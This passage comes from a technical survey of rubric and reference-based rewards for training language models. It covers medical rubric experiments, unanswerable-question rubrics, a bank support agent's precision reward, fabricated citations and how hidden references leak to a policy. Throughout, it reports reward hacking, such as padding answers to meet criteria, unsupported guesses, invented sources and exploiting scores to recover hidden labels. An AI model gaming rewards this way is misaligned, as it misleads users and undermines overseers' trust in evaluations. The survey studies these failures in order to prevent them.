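A perfect judge would remove all these errors, but it would still grade against the same rubric. To test whether accurate grading is enough, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained policy on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

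The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Responses covered more of the subject but also went off topic more and contained more false statements.

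The strong judge limited the drop in overall rating. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison across all four runs, the rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

The result depends partly on what the panel was told to value. When judging without a rubric, it was told to pay special attention to factual correctness, to prefer a short, accurate response to a long list with several errors, and to base the correctness rating on the number of errors, not their share. Across training, meeting more of the criteria that require content was correlated with more incorrect claims (0.20) but not with a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). So the policy may have become wordier without becoming less accurate per statement. That is still worse for patients, because they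 might act on any of the extra false statements.

A different judging prompt can change such a verdict considerably. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same starting model on the same medical prompts and reused this judging prompt. With the usual rubric reward, the trained policy beat the untrained one only 3.1% of the time, and its responses grew to 9,195 characters. They then tried another judging prompt on policies trained with other rewards, and one policy's win rate rose from 14.3% to 65.2%. They didn't report how the policy trained with the usual reward did under the second prompt, but the same gain in percentage points would raise its win rate from 3.1% to 54%.

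All of these preferences come from language models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts, and it agreed with them about as well as experts usually agree with one another. But that check covered whether responses from older models met individual criteria. No clinicians compared the trained and untrained policies' responses. That comparison would be valuable because the machine learning experts in the Meta study preferred the trained policy's plans.

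### What the rubric pays for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward policies for including content and hardly penalise them for errors. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts and measured how often the policy met each kind before and after training.

| What the criterion checks | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
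|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a suitable style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five rows are presence criteria, which ask for something to appear in the response, and they carry 90.2% of the weight. The last two rows carry 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fits neither group. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met in the last two rows fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

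With these weights, the gain on presence criteria adds about 13.4 points to the reward (0.902 × 14.9), and the loss on the others subtracts 0.2. Even if the policy had gone on to fail every criterion about errors and unwanted content, it would have lost only 4.4 points (0.086 × 51.6). The largest improvement was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer without knowing anything about the case.

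Such a rubric puts half its weight on specific facts, and a response that gets one of these facts wrong should earn nothing for it. But most rubrics don't penalize false claims elsewhere in the response. If a policy makes ten extra claims to cover two criteria, it earns credit for two and loses nothing for the other eight, even if they are false.

The imbalance arises because someone with a good answer in front of them can list what it contains, but can't list every way another answer could go wrong. In *RubricHub*, the source of these rubrics, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models draft criteria from a reference response and merged the drafts. The models then compared two excellent responses and added criteria for whatever made them exceptional. Medical prompts ended up with more than thirty criteria each. Since the criteria were drawn from good responses, it's not surprising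 that few of them describe errors.

Asking for criteria about errors doesn't solve this by itself. Gunjal and colleagues had models write "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes, but a policy trained without them scored 37.2% on HealthBench, the same as one trained with them. They suggest that writing a useful pitfall requires anticipating how the model will fail, which often takes human expertise. In one of their published examples, about treating a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, the only pitfall still targets an omission, penalising a response for *not mentioning* the risk of correcting the acidity too fast. One way round this, used in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), is to have a model write poor responses that a draft rubric might overlook, then turn their defects into new criteria.

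### Testing the explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They found that presence criteria, length and false claims rose together, but they didn't change the rubrics to see whether the harm went away. They also trained only once per setting.

Ryu and colleagues saw only a small effect when they changed the rubrics to penalize flaws more heavily, which should help if missing penalties cause the problem. Raising the weights of criteria about unwanted content increased the trained policy's win rate over the untrained one from 3.1% to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors, increased it only to 4.3%.

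This doesn't rule out missing penalties as a cause, because the added criteria may have been too blunt to work. Two criteria among thirty carry little weight. Nearly every long response also fails a criterion that demands no errors anywhere, and a criterion that the whole group fails has no effect on the advantages. The policy then gets no credit for making three errors instead of six. Ryu and colleagues had more success when they scored each sentence separately.

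*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. A response can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras, as was also possible with the battery rubric. In edits to an untrained model's medical answers, naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all.

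The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts three times with each version of the reward. They measured coverage with HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and appropriateness with separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
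| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for complete groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

In response to "My baby has a fever," the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Making responses shorter barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the harm. Changing how the reward combined the criteria, without rewording them, recovered between a third and two-fifths of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that the sum is part of the cause, but most of the loss remained, and in science regrouping the same criteria recovered little.

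The two explanations fit together fairly well. When a penalty is added into a total score, points from other items can outweigh it. In the Meta run, by contrast, breaking a general guideline cancelled the credit for the rubric item concerned. That may be one reason human experts still preferred the trained plans, although research plans and medical advice differ in many other ways.

The harm also depends on the task. Two judges from different companies, scoring without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine but almost always preferred the trained one in writing. They disagreed in science, where one chose the untrained model about 1% of the time and the other about 90%. Three separate studies have now found the result for medicine, but it is too early to expect it wherever developers use rubrics.

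### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

Some questions have no supportable answer, and the right response is to explain why. On these questions, a rubric that gives credit for content may reward the policy for inventing it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 such tasks, each with a question and a small set of documents that cannot settle it.

One task requires a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on prevention for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. The rubric also gave 15 of its 100 points for avoiding any hint of uncertainty. An answer that confidently stated 0.0% scored 100, while an answer explaining that the documents give no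 such figure scored 36.

The test uses four models. A generator reads the question and documents and writes a rubric, with no hint that the question might be unanswerable. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. A judge scores the attacker's answer and an honest answer prepared in advance. A checker compares the attacker's answer with a list of claims that the evidence does and doesn't permit. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer makes a claim the evidence doesn't permit and scores at least as well as the honest one.

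On a set of 150 tasks, the rubrics from eleven generators failed between 8% and 26% of the time, with Claude Opus 5 doing best and GPT-5.4-mini worst. On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three earlier generators had failed on them, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. A crude rubric that only rewarded a decisive, well-cited answer failed on 64% of these, and seven of the eleven generators did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can show the attacker exactly which unsupported claim to make.

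Telling the generators to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming helped only partly. For three generators, failures on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%. Rubrics based on the list of permitted claims never failed on these tasks. This shows that a rubric can work for such questions if its author knows the limits of the evidence, but the result is partly due to the checker using the same list.

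The exact rates are less reliable than the examples because they depend on the checker. On the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The checkers differed in what they counted as breaking the rules, and nobody has established which was right.

Unlike a policy in training, the attacker reads the rubric and is told to beat it. In a smaller test on 18 tasks, Qin and colleagues replaced the attacker with an ordinary model that wrote five answers without seeing the rubric. At least one of the five was honest on 13 tasks, and the rubric's top choice was honest on all 13. Picking answers by rubric score gave a dishonest answer 28% of the time, compared with 44% for picking at random, so the rubrics favoured honesty under mild pressure. Reinforcement learning applies more pressure than a choice among five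 answers, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common in the next batch. The study didn't train a policy, so it is unknown how much of the attacker's success one would reach that way.

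## How unsupported claims earn reward

In the ivermectin task, the rubric required a figure that the evidence couldn't support. A correct rubric can also reward unsupported claims, because a policy gets the same credit for guessing a hidden detail correctly as for knowing it.

### Three properties of a claim

Suppose a user asks how a particular battery cell performed in the cold. The judge has the lab's report on that cell, while the policy has only the question and what it learned in training. Each claim the policy makes may be true or false, the report may or may not confirm it, and the policy may or may not have had a basis for it.

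| Claim in the response | True | Confirmed by the report | Policy had a basis | Earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold raises the cell's internal resistance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| This cell kept 60% of its capacity at −20 °C | yes | yes | no, it guessed | yes |
| This cell weighs 48 grams (a misprint in the report) | no | yes | no, it guessed | yes |
| Charging below freezing can deposit lithium metal | yes | no | yes | no |
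| This cell came from a faulty batch | no | no | no | no |

The judge gives a claim credit if and only if the report confirms it. It therefore rewards a guess that matches a misprint but not the true warning about lithium.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves that neither support nor truth implies the other. It defines a response as grounded in a body of evidence if everything the response states follows from that evidence. Checking this requires only the response and the evidence. For example, a model with documents about Australia's population and largest cities might name Canberra as the capital, which is true but ungrounded if nothing in the documents supports it. If a document wrongly states that water boils at 100 °C at every altitude, a model that repeats this for the summit of Everest gives a grounded but false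 answer.

Karpowicz considers one body of evidence, but training with a hidden reference involves two, the judge's and the policy's. A judge with only the reference can check whether the reference supports a claim. To check whether the policy had a basis for making the claim, the judge also needs the policy's evidence. It can be given the documents the policy retrieved, but nobody can list everything a model can reliably recall from pretraining. Experimenters therefore tend to count only retrieved evidence, and would treat the Canberra answer as unsupported even if the model can reliably recall capitals.

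Correctness and factual support can also move in opposite directions during training. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical agent that searched for evidence was trained only on the outcome. Its correctness score rose by 0.60 while its factual support fell by 0.43. The overall score still improved, from 3.42 to 3.65, so the loss was not visible in it. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, this agent lost only 5 points of accuracy, compared with 17 for an agent trained with the full reward. The outcome-trained agent was evidently answering mostly from memory, some of which may have been reliable.

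### Operators who knew more than the agent

Customer support is a good place to study this problem because companies keep records of human operators' replies to customers, and operators can often see more than an automated agent can. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for a bank's referral programme, which pays customers bonuses for inviting friends. The agent could search the service rules and look up some customer records. Operators could also consult internal information that the agent couldn't reach. The reward used the operators' past replies as references.

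To measure how much of these replies the agent could have drawn from information available to it, the researchers built a checking agent called Walker, based on GPT-5.2. Walker split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for each one in the knowledge base and the recorded customer data. It fully verified 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records, and the rest concerned undocumented rules and procedures.

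Most of the unresolved claims were probably true, since a manual review suggested that operators erred in at most about 5% of the examples inspected. Like the 60% figure in the battery table, these claims matched the reference, but the policy could not establish them. The researchers had also tuned Walker to flag gaps readily. On 100 test examples, it found 90% of the real gaps, but only 66% of the gaps it reported were real. If those rates hold for all the replies, the share of claims without full support was closer to 18% than to 25%.

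### Rewards for coverage and precision

Stoianov and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with GRPO on 4,270 past conversations, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. They built the rewards from two measures. Coverage, c, is the share of the operator's claims that the agent's answer reproduces. Precision, p, is the share of the answer's claims that are supported by evidence the agent itself retrieved. Some rewards combined the two as

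F₁ = 2pc / (p + c)

which is high only when both are high.

The agents were tested on 500 other conversations. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers that GPT-5.5 flagged for making an unsupported statement, distorting the evidence or breaking a service rule. Intent match is the share of all outcomes, including handoffs to an operator, that addressed what the customer needed.

| Reward | Hallucination rate | Intent match |
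|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Coverage of all operator claims | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| F₁ with all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| F₁ with verified claims only | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |

Training on coverage alone made the agent less reliable than it was before training, even when only verified claims counted, because the reward did not penalize unsupported claims. Training on precision alone gave the lowest hallucination rate of the five rewards but also the lowest intent match. An agent can avoid unsupported claims by giving a short reply, ignoring part of the request or handing the customer over. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which models avoided hallucinations by putting less information in their answers.

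Limiting the reference to verified claims changes the expected reward for guessing. Suppose an operator's reply makes four claims, two from the service rules and two from a record the agent can't open. The agent finds the two rules and can then either stop or guess at one of the other claims.

| Answer | F₁ with all four claims | F₁ with the two verified claims |
|---|---|---|
| The two rules | 0.67 | 1.00 |
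| The two rules and a correct guess | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| The two rules and a wrong guess | 0.57 | 0.80 |

If all four claims count, the honest answer can earn at most 0.67, and guessing raises the expected reward when the guess is more than about 71% likely to be right. If only the verified claims count, the honest answer earns the full reward and any guess lowers it, even a correct one. Guessing is therefore never worthwhile at any level of confidence, unlike under the threshold rule for a judge that only compares claims with the reference. This result requires both parts of the reward, because the filter removes the gain from a correct guess and the check against the agent's own evidence penalizes the guess.

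The filter had a modest measured effect, lowering the hallucination rate under F₁ by 6.6 points. Each rate is based on about 400 answers, so the difference is about two standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. Intent match also fell by 4.3 points, perhaps because some of the excluded claims were what the customer wanted to know.

Filtering out unsupported claims worked less well when the agent was trained to imitate the filtered replies. Stoianov and colleagues had a model rewrite the operators' replies without the unsupported claims, then trained an agent to imitate the rewritten versions, and its intent match was only 55.2%. Deleting a claim can leave a reply that is accurate but no longer answers the question, and an agent trained by imitation learns to write such replies. An agent trained on a reward can look for another useful answer, such as one based on a record it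 can open.

### The final reward

For the agent they deployed, Stoianov and colleagues used

R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + r_ret) × w_rule × w_traj

The terms work as follows:

- p is precision. A reply with no factual claims gets at most 0.6, so the agent can't earn full marks by saying nothing that the judge could check.
- c is coverage of the verified claims, normally capped by how well the answer meets the customer's need. An honest refusal of a request that has no answer counts as coverage of at least 0.5.
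- r_ret is a bonus for looking things up. It equals 0.2pq, where q is the share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the agent retrieved.
- w_rule falls from 1 towards 0.4 as the answer breaks more service rules or makes other common support mistakes.
- w_traj reduces the reward for malformed output and for using more than 5,000 tokens.

Suppose an answer makes five factual claims and the agent's evidence supports four of them, so p = 0.8. It reproduces three of the operator's four verified claims and fully addresses the request, so c = 0.75. The core of the reward is then

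0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75) = 0.66

Without the unsupported claim, p would be 1 and the core would rise to 0.825. With the claim left in, if the agent retrieved half of the relevant sections, the bonus adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, for a total of 0.74. If the answer also tells an invited friend how much the inviter will earn, which the rules forbid, w_rule drops to 0.7 and the reward falls to about 0.52.

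This core penalises unsupported claims more consistently than F₁. When coverage is only 0.25, doubling precision from 0.5 to 1 raises F₁ only from 0.33 to 0.40, so an agent with low coverage gains little from being more accurate. The same change nearly doubles the new core, from 0.24 to 0.475. With the lookup bonus and rule penalty unchanged, switching from F₁ to this core lowered the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%.

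The other reward terms also mattered. Early agents trained with F₁ almost stopped searching the knowledge base and answered from memorised patterns. Adding the lookup bonus lowered the hallucination rate from 32.5% to 26.7%, but doubling the bonus raised it to 30.7%, possibly because agents could then reach the maximum reward with less accurate answers. An early version of the rule penalty lowered the rate from 26.7% to 17.2%, and a more detailed version later lowered it from 12.3% to 8.1%. The hallucination rate also counts broken rules, so part of this improvement comes from agents breaking fewer rules rather than making fewer unsupported claims.

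The final agent had a hallucination rate of 8.6%, compared with 13.6% for an agent trained to imitate filtered GPT-5.5 responses. It also gave text answers in more conversations (88.9% compared with 60.2%), so both agents gave a flagged answer in about 8% of all conversations. The final agent's intent match was 71.5%, below the imitator's 80.4% and the untrained model's 89.0%.

The training reduced claims from outside the evidence much more than it reduced distortions of the evidence. Outside claims appeared in 6.0% of the imitator's answers and 0.8% of the final agent's, while distortions appeared in 10.2% and 8.0%. In a constructed example of distortion from the paper, an agent reads that a *status* updates within 96 hours and tells the customer that the *bonus* will arrive within 96 hours.

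GPT-5.5 judged both the training and the test, so the agent could have learned what scores well with that particular judge. Two judges from other model families flagged far fewer answers than GPT-5.5 did, but they also flagged the final agent less often (1.5% and 1.7% of answers) than the imitator (4.5% and 5.2%). Stronger evidence came from a nine-day live trial with 19,118 customers. Human assessors who didn't know which system had written each answer found unsupported factual claims in 0.6% of the final agent's answers and 5.0% of the imitator's.

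Stoianov and colleagues then compared the final agent with the bank's existing rule-based bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the bot. A conversation can close without the customer's problem being solved, but fewer of the agent's customers came back within 48 hours (28.9% compared with 34.1%). Assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of the 722 conversation segments they reviewed. Customer satisfaction was slightly lower with the agent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

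The reward probably contributed little to the gain over the old bot. In the nine-day trial, GPT-5.5, which had none of this training, closed 85.2% of conversations, compared with 84.4% for the final agent and 82.2% for the imitator. The reward's benefit is clearer in the rate of unsupported claims.

Rewarding the agent for resembling the operators was less successful. When Stoianov and colleagues replaced coverage in an F₁-based reward with a mixture of operator style and intent match, the hallucination rate rose from 17.2% to 23.5%. A judge preferred this agent's answers to the final agent's in 74.2% of decided comparisons based on standard operator replies, but in the live trial it closed 78.6% of conversations, the lowest share of the three trained agents.

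### Invented citations

A citation can make an answer look well supported even if the source doesn't exist. If a judge rewards citations without looking them up, an invented source earns as much as a real one. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether this incentive explains why language models make up references, and registered the predictions before querying any model.

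Naboulsi asked twelve open models from three families 900 questions about US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation. Each family included four versions of a model: one that had only been pretrained, one trained to imitate example answers, one that had been through preference training, and the final release. Each model answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Naboulsi then used databases and a language model with web search to check whether the cited works existed.

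The best evidence for the reward-hacking account comes from comparing prompts. Asking for citations raised the share of responses with an invented source from 34.2% to 73.7% in the models with further training. In the base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because they stopped citing. The difference between these two changes is 47.8 points. Length doesn't explain this difference, because in the models with further training, asking for citations produced 28.4 points more fabrication than asking for a long answer.

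Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored the final model's response above the base model's in 86% of pairs from a family not in its training data. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, so it was rewarding the number of citations rather than convincing detail. A judge that counts sources would therefore favour the models that fabricate more, but this result doesn't show that the rewards used to train these models counted sources.

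Other findings count against the account. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on the rarely cited works, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. Fabrication on these questions rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but not significantly more steeply than on well-known works. The first test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. After Naboulsi added three more models, which raised that chance to 83%, the estimated rise was slightly less steep on rarely cited works than on well-known ones.

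It's debatable how much this failed prediction should count. A judge that never checks sources would reward an invented one on any question, so the rise could occur across all questions. The timing of the rise is a bigger problem, because most of it had already appeared after the imitation stage, before preference training or reinforcement learning. Those two later stages were indistinguishable from each other. Imitation could cause this without any reward, if the example answers cite sources that their writers could look up and the model couldn't. One of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, also behaved like the models with further training. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

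The exact rates are also uncertain. In a check of 150 citations, about a fifth of those the system called invented were real, and the system missed about a fifth of the invented ones. Naboulsi alone labelled all 150 citations. The originally registered procedure gives effects in the same direction but smaller, at 33.5 points instead of 47.8 for asking for citations and 12.6 instead of 28.4 for the comparison with long answers.

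The main rival explanation is that the model doesn't know the fact and would invent it even without a reward for citing. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that pretraining alone produces such errors when facts appear only once in the training text. Further training also teaches models to follow instructions, so a model with no source to give may invent one because the prompt asks for it. Naboulsi compares finished models and never varies the reward, so those results fit this explanation too.

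Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by changing the reward. They could train two copies of one model on the same questions, giving one copy credit for every citation and the other no credit for citations. Both copies should invent sources equally often if missing knowledge and following the prompt are the whole explanation, but the copy that earns credit for citing should invent more if the reward contributes. A model that cites more will produce more fake sources even if each citation is just as likely to be real, so the test prompts should require a fixed number of citations but allow the model to say that it has none.

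A third copy could earn credit only for sources that exist. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) already uses a strict version of such a check. It compares every reference with the agent's own search logs and applies a penalty of −1.0 to the whole attempt if any reference is missing. If this copy fabricated less, that would show that checking helps, but not that rewarding citations caused the fabrication, since a penalty can suppress a habit that has another cause. The check also shows only that the agent found the source, not that the source supports the claim.

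Stoianov and colleagues ran a similar experiment on unsupported claims in general, training the same starting model with different rewards. Before this training, the judge flagged unsupported claims in 68.6% of the model's answers, so the model didn't need a reward for coverage to make them, although its developer's own training may have contributed. Rewarding coverage of everything the operators said raised the rate to 82.4%, while rewarding precision lowered it to 24.8%.

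## How hidden material can reach the policy

Hidden reference material can reach the policy even when it is left out of the prompt. An agent that can open files may find the answer key in its working environment. A policy that only reads a prompt and writes a response can still get hidden material from its pretraining data, the wording of the question, the rewards, or any richer feedback the developer adds. These routes differ greatly in how much of the material they reveal.

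### Questions that contain their own criteria

If a model writes both the question and the rubric from the same text, some criteria will probably repeat the question, and the policy can earn credit by paraphrasing it. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in a set of 20,000 research-planning tasks by basing the question and the reference answer on different parts of each paper. A language model summarised each paper's research goal, background, method and experimental design, leaving out the numerical results. The question came from the goal and background, and the reference answer from the method and experimental design. Another model then wrote candidate criteria and kept the ten most important.

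To measure leakage, the researchers showed a language model each question with its rubric and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone.

| Dataset | Criteria inferable from the question |
|---|---|
| Training tasks of Wang and colleagues | 3.7% |
| HealthBench | 11.9% |
| RubricHub, science | 17.4% |
| ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions | 19.2% |
| Meta's machine learning goals | 31.3% |
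| Meta's preprint goals | 34.1% |

On Meta's machine learning goals, about three in ten criteria can be met without anything from the hidden paper. Some of this is reasonable, because a good plan should respect the constraints in the goal. But it's a problem when someone treats the whole score as evidence that the policy worked out what the researchers did. Separating training papers from test papers doesn't help, because the test questions themselves reveal these criteria.

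The 3.7% figure may be too low. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that checked for leakage, also wrote the rubrics for these tasks, and the researchers don't report a human check of its verdicts. It wrote some of the candidate criteria from the question alone, without the reference answer, so it is odd that so few of the final criteria count as inferable from the question. The ranking may have removed most of them, or the checker may have counted only criteria that the question practically states and missed those that any expert would guess from it.

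It is also unclear how much the separation improved training. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on their tasks and another on RubricHub's science prompts, then had language models compare the resulting plans for Meta's machine learning goals. The copy trained on their tasks won 58.1% of the three-way comparisons, against 28.2% for the other copy and 13.7% for the untrained model. But their tasks resemble the test more closely than RubricHub's do, so lower leakage may not be the reason. Criteria that depend on hidden material are also not automatically better for training. In a separate experiment, criteria written from the question alone produced a slightly better policy than criteria written with the reference answer (13.2 against 12.3 on one of their planning tests), and a mixture did best, at 14.2.

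### Documents the policy has already read

The policy may have seen the source in pretraining, as with the Los Alamos documents, so the reward only has to make it more likely to use what it remembers. Robert and Qader describe a clear case of such memory in mathematics, where some models could complete half of the problem statements from a 2024 competition but failed on tests released after their training data ended.

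Suppose the policy has partly memorized the battery report and writes the correct figure in 5% of its responses. About 81% of groups of 32 responses will then contain at least one correct response for GRPO to reinforce. After enough training, the policy may give the figure every time, even though the judge's only feedback was which responses it accepted.

Training can raise scores even when the reward contains no information about the answers. According to Robert and Qader, random rewards can improve the mathematics scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo, two other open model families. The improvement must come from something the Qwen models acquired in pretraining, which could be useful reasoning habits, memorised answers or both. A higher score after training with a hidden reference is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the reference, unless the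 reference documents are newer than the pretraining data, as in Meta's test on recent preprints.

### What repeated scores can carry

Rewards can gradually leak information about a document that the policy has never seen. A score with k possible values carries at most log₂(k) bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The table applies this limit to one response and to a group of 32, assuming that the judge marks each criterion as either met or not met.

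| Reward | Possible values | Most bits per response | Most bits per 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1.0 | 32 |
| Battery rubric, with weights 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 | 2.8 | 90 |
| Ten equal criteria | 11 | 3.5 | 111 |
| Ten criteria with a different total for every combination | 1,024 | 10.0 | 320 |

With ten equally weighted criteria, the reward has only 11 possible values and reveals how many criteria the response met, but not which ones. Unequal weights can reveal more. With the battery rubric, a reward of 0.85 can only mean that the response met the essential and important criteria, while 0.50 could come from two different combinations of criteria.

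The answer to a four-option multiple-choice question holds two bits of information, so the judge's scores on a single group of responses can easily reveal it. If the policy tries each option, training will favour the one the judge accepts.

A long passage is much harder to transmit. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit per character. By that estimate, a 1,000-word passage holds roughly 6,000 bits, and the 111 bits from a group scored on ten equal criteria correspond to about 18 words. Five passes over the same question, with new responses each time, would raise the limit to about 550 bits, or 92 words.

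Actual rewards carry much less information than these limits allow. If the judge accepts 5% of responses, each verdict carries about 0.29 bits on average, and 32 verdicts carry about nine bits.

The policy must also write the right content before a reward can reinforce it. Suppose the battery report includes the cell's nine-digit serial number, and the judge gives credit only for an exact match. The number holds about 30 bits, and 32 accept-or-reject verdicts can convey up to 32 bits. But each wrong guess rules out just one of a billion possibilities, so finding the number would take about 500 million guesses on average. Credit for each correct digit would make this far easier, because training could reinforce partly correct guesses. A detailed rubric helps the policy learn for the same reason, but it also leaks more of the reference.

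Over a whole training set of 70,000 questions, about as many as Los Alamos used for training, the scores could convey much more. With 32 responses to each question and ten equal criteria, one pass could convey up to 7.7 million bits, or nearly a megabyte. If each question has its own passage, at most 111 of those bits come from scoring against any one passage, so scores are a poor way to copy a particular document into the policy. But all of the bits can help the policy learn about something the questions have in common, such as the judge's preference for a certain layout.

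Machine learning competitions have a similar problem, because entrants can submit predictions repeatedly and see how each submission scores against hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no skill at the task. The entrant submits many sets of random predictions, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 yes-or-no labels and 100 random submissions, the combined predictions would be right on about 57% of those labels, but only 50% of new ones. GRPO does something similar when it reinforces responses that scored above the group's average, since some of them did so by luck.

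Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, add noise and reveal the result on the hidden data only when it differs noticeably from the result on the training data. Both methods let researchers reuse a test set more often because each answer reveals less. They are harder to apply to a training reward, since the policy learns less from a reward that carries less information. Choosing among saved versions of the policy by validation score, by contrast, leaks very little. Picking the best of ten reveals at most 3.3 bits about the validation set, however long its documents are.

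### Feedback that contains the reference

Developers who want faster learning can give the policy more than a score. A written comment such as "the report says 35%, not 60%" reveals the hidden figure at once, even if no response contained it. Robert and Qader review a method that gives such feedback, including error messages and a judge's assessments, to a second copy of the model that acts as a teacher. In the original form of on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is given the reference solution instead, and training moves the policy's token probabilities towards the teacher's at each position in the policy's answer.

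Suppose the student has written "At −20 °C, this cell kept", and the report gives 35%. For simplicity, the table treats each figure as one token. The adjustment is the teacher's probability minus the student's. Under the original method, this difference gives the direction and relative size of the change.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
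| 35% | 0.02 | 0.90 | +0.88 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.25 |

With a reward, the policy would have to write "35%" by chance before training could reinforce it. Here, the teacher supplies the figure even if the student writes something else. The information in the teacher's correction is

D = Σ p_teacher × log₂(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum runs over the possible tokens. For this table, D is about 4.6 bits, so the correction at this one position carries more than a score on ten equal criteria can carry about the entire response. Most positions carry far less, because the teacher and student largely agree, but a response may have a thousand of them. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, cite an argument from Thinking Machines Lab that the information in a score stays constant however long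 the response is, while the information in token-by-token targets grows with its length.

### Traces of the hidden records

In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student retains traces of the particular records its teacher read. They trained 15 students on mathematics, medical questions or programming, each with a larger teacher that could see the reference answers. They then tried membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a question and its reference answer tries to work out whether that record was in the training data. A successful attack could reveal, for example, that a hospital had used a certain patient's case.

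The attacker has the student write eight answers and compares its token probabilities with those of eight other models trained the same way on different records. A token counts as evidence of membership if the student gives it a higher probability than all eight comparison models. Every other token counts slightly against membership.

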